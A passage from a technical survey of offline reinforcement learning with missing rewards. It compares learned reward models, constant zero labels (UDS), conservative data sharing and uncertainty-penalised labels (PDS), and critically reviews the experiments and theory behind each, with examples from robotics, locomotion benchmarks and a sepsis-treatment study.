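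The "demonstrations" in the experiment were successful episodes picked at random from the same dataset, each with a 1 in 16 chance. About 15 equally good episodes therefore stayed in the unlabelled set for every one that became a demonstration, which made the false-failure problem severe. But random selection also favoured the method, because it guaranteed that demonstrations looked just like the other successes, as the correction assumes. Human demonstrations often look different from a robot's own successes, and a classifier may then learn to recognise the human. Żołna and colleagues tried a variant that penalises the classifier if it can tell the two sets apart from the first ten frames, before the arm has done anything useful. This variant scored slightly higher than the correction on Slide (224) but much lower on Stack banana (178).

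### Comparisons between trajectories

The usual way to turn people's comparisons of attempts into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It adds up the predicted rewards along each trajectory τ to get a total R(τ), and assumes that

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ( R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, so the loss for each pair is −log σ( R(better) − R(worse) ). *TROFI* (2025) applies this to offline learning by fitting a reward model to ranked trajectories, labelling every transition in the dataset with it, and training a policy with TD3+BC.

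The model assumes that everyone shares a single scale of quality. Swamy and colleagues note that this is unreasonable when the comparisons come from many people. If half the raters strongly prefer one attempt and half strongly prefer the other, the model scores the two as equally good, which none of the raters believes. And because each comparison concerns a whole trajectory, the network has to divide the total among the steps itself.

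Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, applied the method to hospital records to learn a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The records include survival, but survival doesn't distinguish a quick recovery from one that leaves lasting damage, so they used a language model to grade 25,370 intensive-care stays from 1 to 5 based on their discharge summaries. Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries, and the model's grades agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

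The team paired stays with different grades and trained a reward model on 48 clinical variables and the doses given in each four-hour period. Their loss extends the Bradley-Terry one:

loss = w · log( 1 + exp( m − [ R(better) − R(worse) ] ) )

When w = 1 and m = 0, this is the ordinary loss. The weight w grows with the difference in grades and with how informative the two summaries are about sepsis treatment. The margin m also grows with the difference in grades, so a patient who recovered well has to score further above one who died than above one who recovered partly.

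On held-out patients, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the grades. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the grades among patients and retrained, the new rewards were almost uncorrelated with outcomes such as death or days without organ support. The learned reward therefore reflects information in the summaries.

Whether it leads to better treatment is much less clear. Tan and colleagues trained a policy with CQL and measured how far each patient's actual doses were from its recommendations. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. This association was stronger than for policies trained on conventional rewards. The association with mortality was about as strong as for a policy trained on survival alone. Records of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam showed the same pattern, but it was weaker.

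The team describes these results as associations, and deterioration after admission is an obvious alternative explanation. The policy recommends little treatment for milder cases. Patients who deteriorate after admission receive more drugs, so their treatment moves further from the recommendations, and they also do worse. The analysis adjusts for patients' condition at the start but not for later deterioration. It also found that patients whose treatment differed from the policy's advice received more fluids and vasopressors, but this is almost true by definition for a policy that favours low doses.

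### Resemblance to success

Instead of learning from judgments, a reward model can measure how closely a transition resembles successful behaviour. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, needed only one good trajectory. Their method uses two networks that each turn a pair of successive states into a list of numbers. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, g, learns to match f's output on the transitions in the good trajectory. It then tends to match well on similar transitions and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the mismatch can serve as a penalty:

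r̂(s, s′) = −‖ f(s, s′) − g(s, s′) ‖²

For the D4RL locomotion tasks, the formula 10 · exp(5 r̂) then turns this into a reward between 0 and 10. Chaudhary and Behera labelled all nine datasets this way and trained IQL on them with ten random seeds. The average score was 81.5, compared with 76.9 for IQL with the true rewards.

The good trajectory was the one with the highest true return in each dataset. Choosing it required rewards for the whole dataset, which a lab with missing rewards would not have. A person could perhaps pick a good trajectory by watching a few, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse an ordinary choice would be. The method also cannot identify a good transition that looks nothing like the example.

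Chaudhary and Behera give a theorem to show that the mismatch is larger on average in the full dataset than in the good trajectory. The proof is wrong because it assumes that *some* unfamiliar transitions have a larger mismatch and concludes that unfamiliar transitions do *on average*. Suppose the mismatch is 1 on expert transitions, 2 on a tenth of the unfamiliar ones and 0 on the rest. The theorem's assumptions hold, but unfamiliar transitions average only 0.2. The case for the method therefore rests on how networks behave in practice and on the experiments.

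Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, use many demonstrations, including videos of people, and adjust the comparison to the situation. Their model compresses each camera image into a set of numbers. From the recent images and an instruction such as "put the cucumber on the plate", it predicts how these numbers would change over the next half second if the robot were succeeding. The reward compares the actual change u with the predicted change v:

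score = cos(u, v) · m − 0.3 (1 − m), where m = exp( −| log( ‖u‖ / ‖v‖ ) | )

The cosine is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The factor m is 1 if they are equally large. A perfect match scores 1, a change in the right direction but half as large scores 0.35, and no movement scores about −0.3. A stalled robot therefore receives a negative reward, whereas models that estimate progress may keep giving it positive reward for earlier progress.

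The team first tested the labels on 400 real-robot trajectories from four tasks. A randomly chosen success had a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time. The figure was 93% for Robometer and 41%, worse than chance, for Robo-Dopamine, another progress model. But the first two figures are less impressive than they look, because all 166 failures came from a robot policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations. A score that only distinguished human control from robot control, and was otherwise random, would also reach 93%. Without the instruction, the new model's figure fell to 80%, which suggests that its score also depends on the task.

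A separate collection of quality-rated robot attempts at 40 tasks is more informative. In the poorly rated attempts, the new model gave 74.5% of steps a reward below the neutral level for the task, compared with 41.3% for Robometer and 6.1% for Robo-Dopamine.

For the policy test, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained a policy on 50 demonstrations per task and recorded 50 of its attempts at each. Each reward model labelled all 100 trajectories per task, and a value network trained on those labels then steered the policy. Over 200 trials, the success rate was 34.5% with the new labels, 28% with Robometer's, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine's and 17% without steering. The lead over the unsteered policy is too large to be luck, but it reflects the 50 extra trajectories per task as well as the rewards. Only the labels differ in the comparison with Robometer, and that 6.5-point lead is only about 1.4 standard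 errors.

Labels made a much larger difference in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model, DiTaR, is designed to separate changes that matter for the task from changes in lighting or camera angle. The team labelled the same 150 real-robot demonstrations with each of four reward models and trained a policy with IQL on each version. Over 30 trials, the success rates were 16.7%, 26.7% and 43.3% for three earlier reward models and 83.3% for DiTaR. Only the labels differed, so they must account for most of the gap. However, the team did not report a success rate for plain imitation of the demonstrations. If imitation would also have succeeded in most trials, the experiment shows mainly that the other three models' labels did harm.

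*Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a more cautious use of predicted progress. For each of four real-robot tasks, the researchers collected 60 attempts and scored each attempt by the average of its three highest progress estimates. They put more copies of the better attempts in the training data and trained the policy by imitation. The reward model only has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so an error on a single step has little effect. A general-purpose vision-language model gave mixed results as the reward model, and a version specialised for robots improved the policies more consistently.

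### The 1% experiment

The experiment by Romeo and Bagdanov remains the most straightforward test of direct imputation. They trained the reward model for 300 passes over the labelled 1% of each dataset and ran each algorithm with five random seeds. On average, imputation brought TD3+BC close to its score with all the true rewards but left IQL far below its own.

Romeo and Bagdanov's individual results provide information that the averages don't, because they include scores on each full dataset for behavioural cloning, which uses every transition and no rewards.

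| Dataset | Cloning, no rewards | TD3+BC, imputed | TD3+BC, true | IQL, imputed | IQL, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.6 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Hopper medium | 52.9 | 58.1 | 59.3 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 75.3 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 69.9 | 78.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 36.6 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 32.7 | 44.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 18.1 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 26.4 | 94.7 |
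| Walker2d medium-replay | 26.0 | 69.2 | 81.8 | 47.4 | 73.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 55.2 | 87.9 | 90.7 | 51.8 | 86.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 52.5 | 83.7 | 98.0 | 22.9 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.5 | 89.3 | 110.1 | 107.4 | 109.6 |

Cloning averages about 52. Using the other 99% of the transitions without any rewards was therefore enough to gain about 43 of the 59 points that TD3+BC gained over the labelled 1%. IQL with imputed rewards averaged slightly less than cloning and beat it on only three of the nine datasets.

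The remaining gain for TD3+BC varies by dataset. It beat cloning by 5 to 8 points on the medium datasets, where the behaviour is fairly uniform, and by more than 30 points on four of the six mixed datasets. This is the pattern to expect if the predicted rewards helped the algorithm tell good behaviour from bad. Walker2d medium-expert is the exception, with TD3+BC scoring 18 points below cloning.

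IQL's failure on Hopper medium-expert is harder to explain. It scored less than half as much as cloning, yet TD3+BC did well there with rewards filled in by the same method, so the predictions must have been of some use. IQL can also learn from estimated rewards on this dataset, since Chaudhary and Behera used it with their own estimates and reached 104.8. One possible reason for the failure is that IQL gives exponentially more weight to actions that seem better than average, so moderate errors in the rewards could have a large effect on which actions it copies. TD3+BC's penalty for departing from the recorded action may have limited the effect of such errors. Romeo and Bagdanov did not test either explanation.

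The algorithms were also trained with more true rewards and no imputed ones. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC scored 58.45 when trained on 5% of the transitions with their true rewards, well below the 87.88 it reached with 1% labelled and the rest imputed. But this run still left out 95% of the transitions, so it has the same weakness as the 1% baseline.

Small differences in the table mean little because the true-reward and cloning scores come from the original IQL paper and may not have been calculated the same way as the others. Romeo and Bagdanov write in one place that they averaged the last ten transitions of each test episode, and in another that they averaged whole returns.

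More importantly, the paper does not state how the 1% of labelled transitions were chosen. If they were picked at random, a full-length episode of 1,000 steps would have about ten labels, and fewer than one such episode in 20,000 would have none. Most missing rewards would then lie between recorded ones from the same episode, so the model could interpolate, which is easy when the reward is mostly forward speed. A harder test would keep labels only from the medium half of a medium-expert dataset and have the model predict rewards for the expert half, where the robot moves faster than in any labelled example.

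The experiment also lacks a run that fills in every missing reward with the same constant. The closest comparison is cloning, which uses all the transitions and no rewards, but it is a different algorithm. We therefore can't tell whether TD3+BC's lead of about 17 points over cloning comes from the predicted rewards or from the way TD3+BC uses the data.

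## The view that a constant label is enough

Researchers can also fill in missing rewards without a reward model. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) kept the recorded rewards, gave every unlabelled transition the lowest reward the task allows, and ran an ordinary offline algorithm on all the data. They call this unlabeled data sharing (UDS). The constant label is usually zero, because the reward scale can always be shifted to make the lowest reward zero.

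A policy can learn from such labels because the recursion for action values passes value back from later states to earlier steps. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching one spot in a maze and 0 for every other step, and a few labelled demonstrations reach that spot. In an old recording, the robot wanders out of a side corridor and onto the demonstrated route, and every step is labelled 0. The last step leads to a state from which the demonstrations reach the goal, so its value is γ times the value of that state, and the step before it has a value of γ² times the state's value. The zero labels are therefore enough for a policy to learn the way out of the corridor, and they are also correct, since the robot received no reward on the way.

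Yu and colleagues note that an earlier method, COG, had already used zeros for old data that was not enough to solve the new task and whose true reward was zero. They go further and argue that zeros often work even when the true reward for many of the unlabelled transitions was positive.

### What the guarantee covers

Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return of the learned policy π. Let β be the behaviour policy of the combined dataset, a mixture of whatever produced the labelled and unlabelled parts. With high probability,

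J(π) ≥ J(β) − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement

The reward bias is the amount by which wrong labels exaggerate π's advantage over β. The sampling error comes from having a limited number of examples of each state. It grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with the difference between π and β, and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The policy improvement is αD(π, β)/(1 − γ), where D measures how much π differs from β and α is the strength of the algorithm's penalty for differing. On the filled-in rewards, π must gain at least this much over β, or the algorithm would have done better to stay at β.

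Unlabelled data reduce the sampling error but may add reward bias. Yu and colleagues describe three cases in which they expect the reduction in sampling error to outweigh any added bias.

In one case, the labelled transitions are a random sample. If the sample is 1% and every other transition gets a reward of zero, the average label for any state and action is 1% of its true reward. All rewards shrink by the same factor, so every policy keeps its rank and adding the unlabelled data does no harm. The penalty for leaving the data does not shrink with the rewards, however, so it may need retuning. If Romeo and Bagdanov chose their 1% at random, their experiment is an example of this case, and a constant label would have been a serious alternative to their reward model.

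Another case depends on the quality of the unlabelled data. If the behaviour was poor, its true rewards were close to zero, so the zero labels are nearly right. If the behaviour was excellent, the labels are badly wrong, but the good behaviour raises J(β), the starting point of the bound, and a conservative algorithm stays near good data regardless of the labels.

The remaining case is a long task with a lot of unlabelled data. Sampling error grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while reward bias grows only in proportion to it, so reducing sampling error helps more in long tasks. However, the argument holds only if the number of examples per state grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The paper's Hopper experiments had at most 100 unlabelled transitions for each labelled one.

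The bound compares the learned policy with β, not with the policy that the labelled data alone would have produced, so in all three cases it does not guarantee that adding the unlabelled data helps. For example, adding a million random transitions to 10,000 expert ones greatly lowers J(β), and a policy much worse than the expert can then satisfy the bound. The theorem's proof also assumes that every state and action appears somewhere in the dataset.

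### Errors that only go down

The case against reward models comes from the formula for the reward bias:

reward bias = Σ [ d_β(s, a) − d_π(s, a) ] · [ r(s, a) − r̂(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

This is the earlier formula for comparing two policies, with β as the old policy and the sign reversed. Under UDS, r̂ is the average label for the state and action, including the zeros.

A zero label is never higher than the true reward, so the second bracket is never negative. Where π goes more often than the data did, the first bracket is negative, so the product reduces the bias. The policy's true reward there is at least as high as its labelled reward. A reward model can overestimate the reward, and training then draws π towards the places where its estimates are too high. Both brackets are negative there, so their product adds to the bias.

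The earlier example, where A gives a reward of 0.5, B gives 0.6 and C has no labels, shows how large the difference can be. The recordings are again 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, and each policy trains until it always picks the action with the highest label.

| Label for C | Learned policy | If C really pays 0.2 | If C really pays 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (reward model) | always C | bias 0.63, return 0.2 | bias 0.09, return 0.8 |
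| 0 (UDS) | always B | bias 0.02, return 0.6 | bias 0.08, return 0.6 |

If C's true reward is 0.2, the reward model's bias is (0.1 − 1) × (0.2 − 0.9) = 0.63. The learned policy appears to be better than the recorded behaviour by 0.315 but is actually worse by 0.315. With the zero label, the only bias comes from abandoning C, which made up 10% of the recordings, so the bias is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. In general, the bias from zero labels cannot exceed the true reward of the unlabelled transitions, averaged over the whole dataset and divided by 1 − γ.

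The last column shows a loss that the formula leaves out. If C's reward is 0.8, the UDS policy still picks B and gets 0.2 less reward than it could at every decision. Its bias is only 0.08, because the formula compares the policy with the recorded behaviour and not with the best policy available. Zero labels steer the policy away from unlabelled actions, whether they are good or bad. The argument therefore supports caution about high predictions, but it does not show that a constant label works better than a reasonably accurate reward model.

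The asymmetry also depends on the data being fixed. In *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied agents that can keep acting. They deliberately labelled old recordings too high, adding a bonus to the predicted reward wherever the situation was unfamiliar. The inflated labels lead the agent to those situations, where it collects the true reward and the label falls to its proper level. In offline learning the agent collects no new data, so the error stays.

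### Mazes, doors and drawers

Yu and colleagues ran their comparisons with CQL. For AntMaze, they combined ten labelled expert demonstrations (about 10,000 transitions) with a million unlabelled transitions from journeys to other places. In the medium maze, UDS scored 82.7, compared with 83.1 for training with all the true rewards and 17.2 for training on the labelled data alone. In the large maze, UDS scored 33.1, compared with 50.2 with true rewards and 0.7 with the labelled data alone.

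The reward model scored 0.0 in both mazes, as did two other methods that learn rewards from examples of success. Yu and colleagues suspect the models had too few labels to generalise. But the reward in this task depends only on being near one spot, so it is odd that a reward model did worse than discarding the unlabelled data. The result may be due to that particular model as much as to reward models in general.

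Zero was also the correct reward for nearly all of the borrowed data here. In a version of AntMaze with several goals, where the training data for each goal includes data borrowed from the others, only 4.3% of the borrowed data succeeded in the medium maze and 1.6% in the large one.

The second set of tasks, from the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World, has many more wrong labels. The arm faces a table with a door and a drawer, and it earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Opening the door and closing the drawer each had 152,000 labelled transitions of mixed quality, while the other two tasks had 2,000 expert transitions. Training on each task could also use the other tasks' data, but without their rewards.

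| Task | Borrowed data that succeeded | Labelled only | UDS | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 47.4% | 14.5% | 51.9% | 0.0% |
| Close door | 99.2% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 99.3% |
| Open drawer | 0.1% | 16.0% | 61.8% | 13.3% |
| Close drawer | 91.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 50.3% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% | 56.4% | 41.0% |

Yu and colleagues point out that UDS did best on average, even though about 60% of the borrowed data should have had a reward but was labelled zero. This is less impressive when the tasks are considered separately. The door usually starts out closed in the data from other tasks, so nearly all of that data counts as success at closing the door, but UDS labels it as failure. UDS scored 12.3% on that task, while the reward model, which only had to recognise a closed door, reached 99.3%. Successes at closing the drawer are mislabelled in the same way, but that task already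 had enough labelled data. For opening the drawer, the zeros were correct.

That leaves door opening as the only task where UDS gained a lot despite many wrong labels, and the evidence on it is mixed. The 51.9% success rate has a margin of error of 25 points. In a separate experiment on the same task, also with 152,000 labelled transitions, UDS never succeeded, while the labelled data alone gave a success rate of 14.8%. Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. With only 2,000 labelled transitions, UDS reached 58.8% with expert labels and 74.2% with medium-quality ones, roughly double or more the results without sharing. Yu and colleagues conclude that shared data help most when the labelled data are scarce and narrow.

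Wrong labels did no visible damage on ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm uses camera images to lift and place objects. UDS averaged 67.3%, compared with 66.4% for sharing with true rewards and 60.8% for the labelled data alone.

### Good and bad mixtures

Yu and colleagues then used 10,000 labelled transitions and a million unlabelled ones from Hopper, and varied the quality of each set. Half of each training batch came from the labelled set, so its 10,000 transitions had as much influence as the million unlabelled ones.

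| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled only | UDS | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

UDS did worse than training on the labelled data alone in two rows, for different reasons. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, it scored 12 points lower, but using the true rewards gave the same score, so the harm came from the extra data rather than the zero labels. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the true rewards would have raised the score by 10 points, while the zeros lowered it by 19, so the zeros did the harm. Yu and colleagues reason that medium data already cover a fair range of states, so random data add too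 little to make up for the bias. This is plausible, but they did not calculate the terms of the bound, and it is hard to see how anyone could have used the theorem to predict the failure.

The largest gains came from unlabelled expert data, where the zeros are most wrong. A policy that imitated those recordings might have scored just as well, but the comparison didn't include one, so it's unclear how much the labels contributed. The amount of data also matters. With random labelled data and only 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions, UDS scored 10.0, while training with the true rewards scored 71.9. With 100,000 expert transitions, UDS scored 81.8.

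More labels narrow the gap between the reward model and UDS. With 10,000 expert labels and a million unlabelled medium transitions, the reward model scored 51.7 and UDS scored 64.4. With 20,000 labels, they scored 96.7 and 99.2 respectively.

### Sharing only part of the data

Researchers knew before UDS appeared that extra data could hurt performance. In *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated walker to run forwards, run backwards and jump. With 5,000 expert transitions for jumping, the policy had a return of 1,575. When they added 28 times as much data from the two running tasks, the return fell to 885, even though a formula supplied the true jumping reward for every transition. Offline algorithms keep the policy near the data, and most of the data now came from a robot that wasn't jumping well.

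Their remedy, conservative data sharing (CDS), admits a transition from another task only if

Q̂(s, a) ≥ a chosen percentile of Q̂ over the task's own data

where Q̂ is the cautious value estimate that an algorithm such as CQL produces. The algorithm repeats this check throughout training as its estimates change. A simpler rule, which admitted a transition only if it brought the data closer to the learned policy, turned out too strict on the door and drawer tasks. With true rewards, CDS raised the walker's average return over the three tasks to 1,014, against 781 for sharing everything and 927 for sharing nothing.

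CDS needs the true reward of each transition it considers. The 2022 paper removes this requirement by combining CDS with zero labels. In practice, CDS gives each transition a weight instead of a yes-or-no decision:

weight = σ( [ Q̂(s, a) − threshold ] / τ )

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, and τ sets how sharply the weight rises. A transition exactly at the threshold gets a weight of one half, and one far below it gets a weight near zero. In the single-task experiments, the threshold was the median value of the labelled data.

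The theory behind this asks which mixture of data makes the reward bias smallest. Yu and colleagues find that each state and action should appear in proportion to

√( its share of the labelled data × its occupancy under the learned policy )

The best mixture therefore concentrates on places that the labelled data and the policy both visit. Occupancies are hard to estimate from a fixed dataset, so CDS approximates this mixture.

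| Test | Labelled only | UDS | UDS with CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert labels, medium unlabelled | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 |
| Hopper, medium labels, random unlabelled | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 |
| AntMaze, large | 0.7 | 33.1 | 47.1 |
| Doors and drawers, average | 33.4% | 56.4% | 71.2% |
| Camera-image tasks, average | 60.8% | 67.3% | 75.0% |

Selection turned both of UDS's losses on Hopper into small gains, and on the camera-image tasks it did as well as CDS with true rewards (74.8%). On the door-closing task, success rose from 12.3% to 54.0%, but the margin of error was 42.5 points.

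The method is circular because the values that decide which transitions to admit come from training on the same zeros. An unlabelled success that neither resembles a labelled success nor leads to one can get a low value, and the filter may then discard it. Selection should therefore help more when much of the unlabelled data is poor than when good data has been wrongly labelled zero. One result is consistent with this. On Hopper, with random labels and only 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions, adding CDS changed the score from 10.0 to 10.1.

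### Rewards at every step

Constant labels suit tasks with a single reward for success, provided success is rare in the unlabelled data. Most unlabelled steps then do earn zero, and a few labelled successes are enough to mark the goal. A running robot earns a different amount at every step, so giving all its unlabelled steps the same label removes the difference in reward between running well and running badly.

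Yu and colleagues tried UDS on the three walker tasks, using the lowest reward in each task's own data as the label. UDS averaged 797, below the 927 for the labelled data alone, although they write that UDS beat it by a large margin. Only the version with CDS beat the labelled data, averaging 1,029. The reward model did worst, at 507.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, ran a broader test on the nine locomotion datasets that Romeo and Bagdanov used. To test UDS, they kept the true rewards for the best episode in each dataset, gave every other transition the minimum reward, and trained with IQL. The average score was 55.0, only slightly above the 51.9 for plain imitation of the whole dataset. ORIL's learned rewards gave 65.4 and the true rewards 76.9. Luo and colleagues' own method scored 76.2. It matches the steps of each episode with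 those of the best episode so that the total distance is as small as possible, then gives higher rewards to steps that are closer to their matches. UDS cannot rank the unlabelled episodes, and even with ten labelled episodes it reached only 64.0.

Romeo and Bagdanov did not run IQL with a constant label, so Luo and colleagues' result is the closest substitute. Romeo and Bagdanov's IQL policies averaged 48.8 with predicted rewards, about six points below Luo and colleagues' result with a constant. The comparison is rough because one experiment kept the labels for one whole episode and the other kept a scattered 1%. But it raises the possibility that IQL would have done better without Romeo and Bagdanov's reward model.

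### Later tests against reward models

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison between UDS and a reward model, using IQL instead of CQL, and mostly got the opposite result. On the door and drawer tasks, the reward model had an average return of 105.5, while UDS had 57.2, barely more than the labelled data alone (52.4). On AntMaze with several goals, the reward model scored higher than UDS in all four versions of the medium maze, with 26.2 against 15.8 in one of them. The reward model's zero scores in the 2022 experiments were therefore not inevitable.

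In Hu and colleagues' results on Hopper, with 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled transitions, the better method depended on which part of the data was good. With expert labelled data and random unlabelled data, UDS scored 53.3 and the reward model 27.9. When the two were swapped, UDS scored 4.3 and the reward model 84.7. UDS probably did so badly there because Hopper gives a bonus for staying upright. The random labelled data includes that bonus while the unlabelled expert data gets zeros, so the labels rank the random behaviour higher. Yu and colleagues had scored 95.9 with the same pairing, but they had 100 times as much expert data as labelled data, and Hu and colleagues had only twice as much.

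Hu and colleagues also point out that more data of the same kind do not cure the errors. The average label error under UDS is

[ N₁ / (N₀ + N₁) ] × average true reward of the unlabelled transitions

where N₀ and N₁ again count the labelled and unlabelled transitions. If both numbers double, the error stays the same, whereas a reward model can improve as labels accumulate. In their framework, UDS is the extreme case of lowering each predicted reward according to its uncertainty, with a penalty so large that every prediction falls to zero.

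The method remains in use. Zhang and colleagues described it in 2026 as surprisingly effective despite its bias, and *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) uses it as the standard training step in a study of which states to label when labels are expensive. A constant is convenient there because it requires no reward model, so differences between ways of choosing labels cannot come from how well such a model generalises.

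## The view that uncertain labels should be lowered or constrained

A zero label ignores whatever the labelled data reveal about the missing rewards, while plain prediction does not account for how uncertain each estimate is. Hu and colleagues proposed a compromise, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), which lowers each prediction according to its uncertainty. Other methods limit the damage from bad labels by restricting the range of the labels, the transitions that receive them or the policy that learns from them.

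### From a prediction to a cautious label

PDS starts with ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a small penalty on large weights. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, φ(s, a)ᵀθ. The method finds the weights θ̂ that minimise

Σ over labelled data of [ φᵀθ − r ]² + ν‖θ‖²

where ν is a small constant. Other weights fit almost as well, so the next step is to draw a confidence region around θ̂, which contains the true weights with a chosen probability such as 95%:

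(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂) ≤ α², where Λ = νI + Σ over labelled data of φφᵀ

The number α sets the size of the region. The matrix Λ sets its shape, making the region narrow in directions of feature space with many labels and wide in directions with few. Each transition then gets the lowest reward that any weights in the region would give it, or zero if that is negative:

label = max( φᵀθ̂ − αu, 0 ), where u = √( φᵀΛ⁻¹φ )

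Here, u is the uncertainty. The labels have a floor of zero because the theory assumes that true rewards are never negative. In tasks where episodes can end early, the floor also prevents a policy from raising its return by ending the episode to avoid negative labels.

To see how the label moves in the drug-dose example, suppose there are 100 labels averaging 0.5 for a dose of 1 unit (action A) and 100 averaging 0.6 for a dose of 2 units (action B). The features are a constant and the dose, with α = 2 and ν small enough to ignore.

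| Dose | Prediction | Uncertainty u | PDS label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 (B) | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 (C) | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |

The predicted reward keeps rising with the dose, but beyond dose 2 the labels fall because the uncertainty grows faster than the prediction. At dose 5 the label is zero, which is the reward the UDS method gives every unlabelled transition.

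C's label rises as the first two doses get more labels. It is zero with 40 labels at each dose and 0.56 with 1,000. With more than 2,000, it passes 0.6, the recorded reward for B, so a policy trained on these labels switches to C. The theory is stricter. Its formula for α gives about 5 in this example at 95% confidence and 100 labels per dose, and with that α, C would need roughly 18,000 labels at each of the other two doses to overtake B.

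All of this relies on the reward being linear in the dose. Suppose a dose of 3 units is toxic and C's true reward is only 0.2. With 10,000 labels at each of the first two doses, C's label is 0.66, and the policy chooses C. The penalty is almost zero because it measures how well the labels determine the line, not whether the reward is linear. If each action had its own feature instead, C's label would stay at zero no matter how many labels A and B had.

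*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends PDS to nonlinear rewards using kernel ridge regression, which predicts a transition's reward from its similarity to labelled transitions. As in the linear version, the filled-in reward falls to zero when labelled data are scarce or the unlabelled data are very different from them. The extension replaces the assumption of linearity with an assumption about which transitions count as similar.

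### Why low labels are safer

If the confidence region contains the true weights, the label is never above the true reward and is at most 2αu below it. Zhang and colleagues use these two facts to derive their bound in three steps, where π is the learned policy and π* is the best one.

1. The true return of π is at least its imputed return, because no label is too high.
2. The imputed return of π is at most Γ below that of π*, where Γ is the offline algorithm's own error on the labels it received.
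3. The imputed return of π* falls short of its true return by at most 2α/(1 − γ) times the average uncertainty along its path.

Adding these up gives

shortfall ≤ Γ + [ 2α / (1 − γ) ] × (average of u over the states and actions that π* visits)

An ordinary reward model fails at the first step because one large overestimate anywhere in the dataset can make a bad policy look good. If labels are never too high, errors matter only along the path of the best policy, π*. Zero labels also satisfy the first step, but they can be far too low along π*'s whole path, even when the labelled data determine the rewards there.

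Zhang and colleagues' proof also fills a gap in the original theory. Hu and colleagues proved their theorem for a slightly different method, which labels every transition using the single set of weights in the confidence region that gives the lowest estimated value. Finding those weights is hard, so they recommend taking the lowest reward for each transition separately. This is more pessimistic, because there may be no single set of weights that gives the lowest reward for every transition. In the table above, the labels for doses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25, which do not lie on a straight line, so no single set of weights could produce all three.

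Unlabelled data shrink only the dynamics part of Hu and colleagues' own bound. To show what this means in practice, they compare the bound with and without the unlabelled data:

(bound with) / (bound without) ≈ √( N₀C₀ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) ) + 2(1 − γ) / (c√d)

N₀ and N₁ are again the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, C₀ and C₁ are their coverage coefficients, d is the number of features, and c is a constant of at least 1. If there are 99 unlabelled transitions of the same quality for every labelled one, the first term is 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and 16 features, the second is at most 0.005. The bound therefore falls by about 90%, and adding more unlabelled data cannot take it below the second term.

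The second term is small mainly because the dynamics part of the bound is so large, and that part comes from the offline algorithm used in the proof, so these numbers don't show that uncertainty about the reward hardly matters. Hu and colleagues note that an algorithm with a tighter guarantee would raise the second term to at least the order of √(1 − γ), or about 0.1 in this example. The ratio also compares guarantees, not returns, so it can't show that a particular dataset has enough labels.

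### Ten networks in place of a formula

Neural networks have no simple equivalent of Λ. For practical use, Hu and colleagues therefore train ten reward networks on the same labels from different random starting weights. Where labels are plentiful the networks should agree, and elsewhere their predictions should drift apart. The standard deviation σ of the ten predictions takes the place of u, and the label is

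max( lowest of the ten predictions − kσ, 0 )

The lowest of ten predictions is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below their average, so this label is cautious even when k is zero. The right k varies between tasks, and Hu and colleagues set it with a rule based on average rewards:

k = 25 × max( m₀ − m₁, 0 ) / m₀

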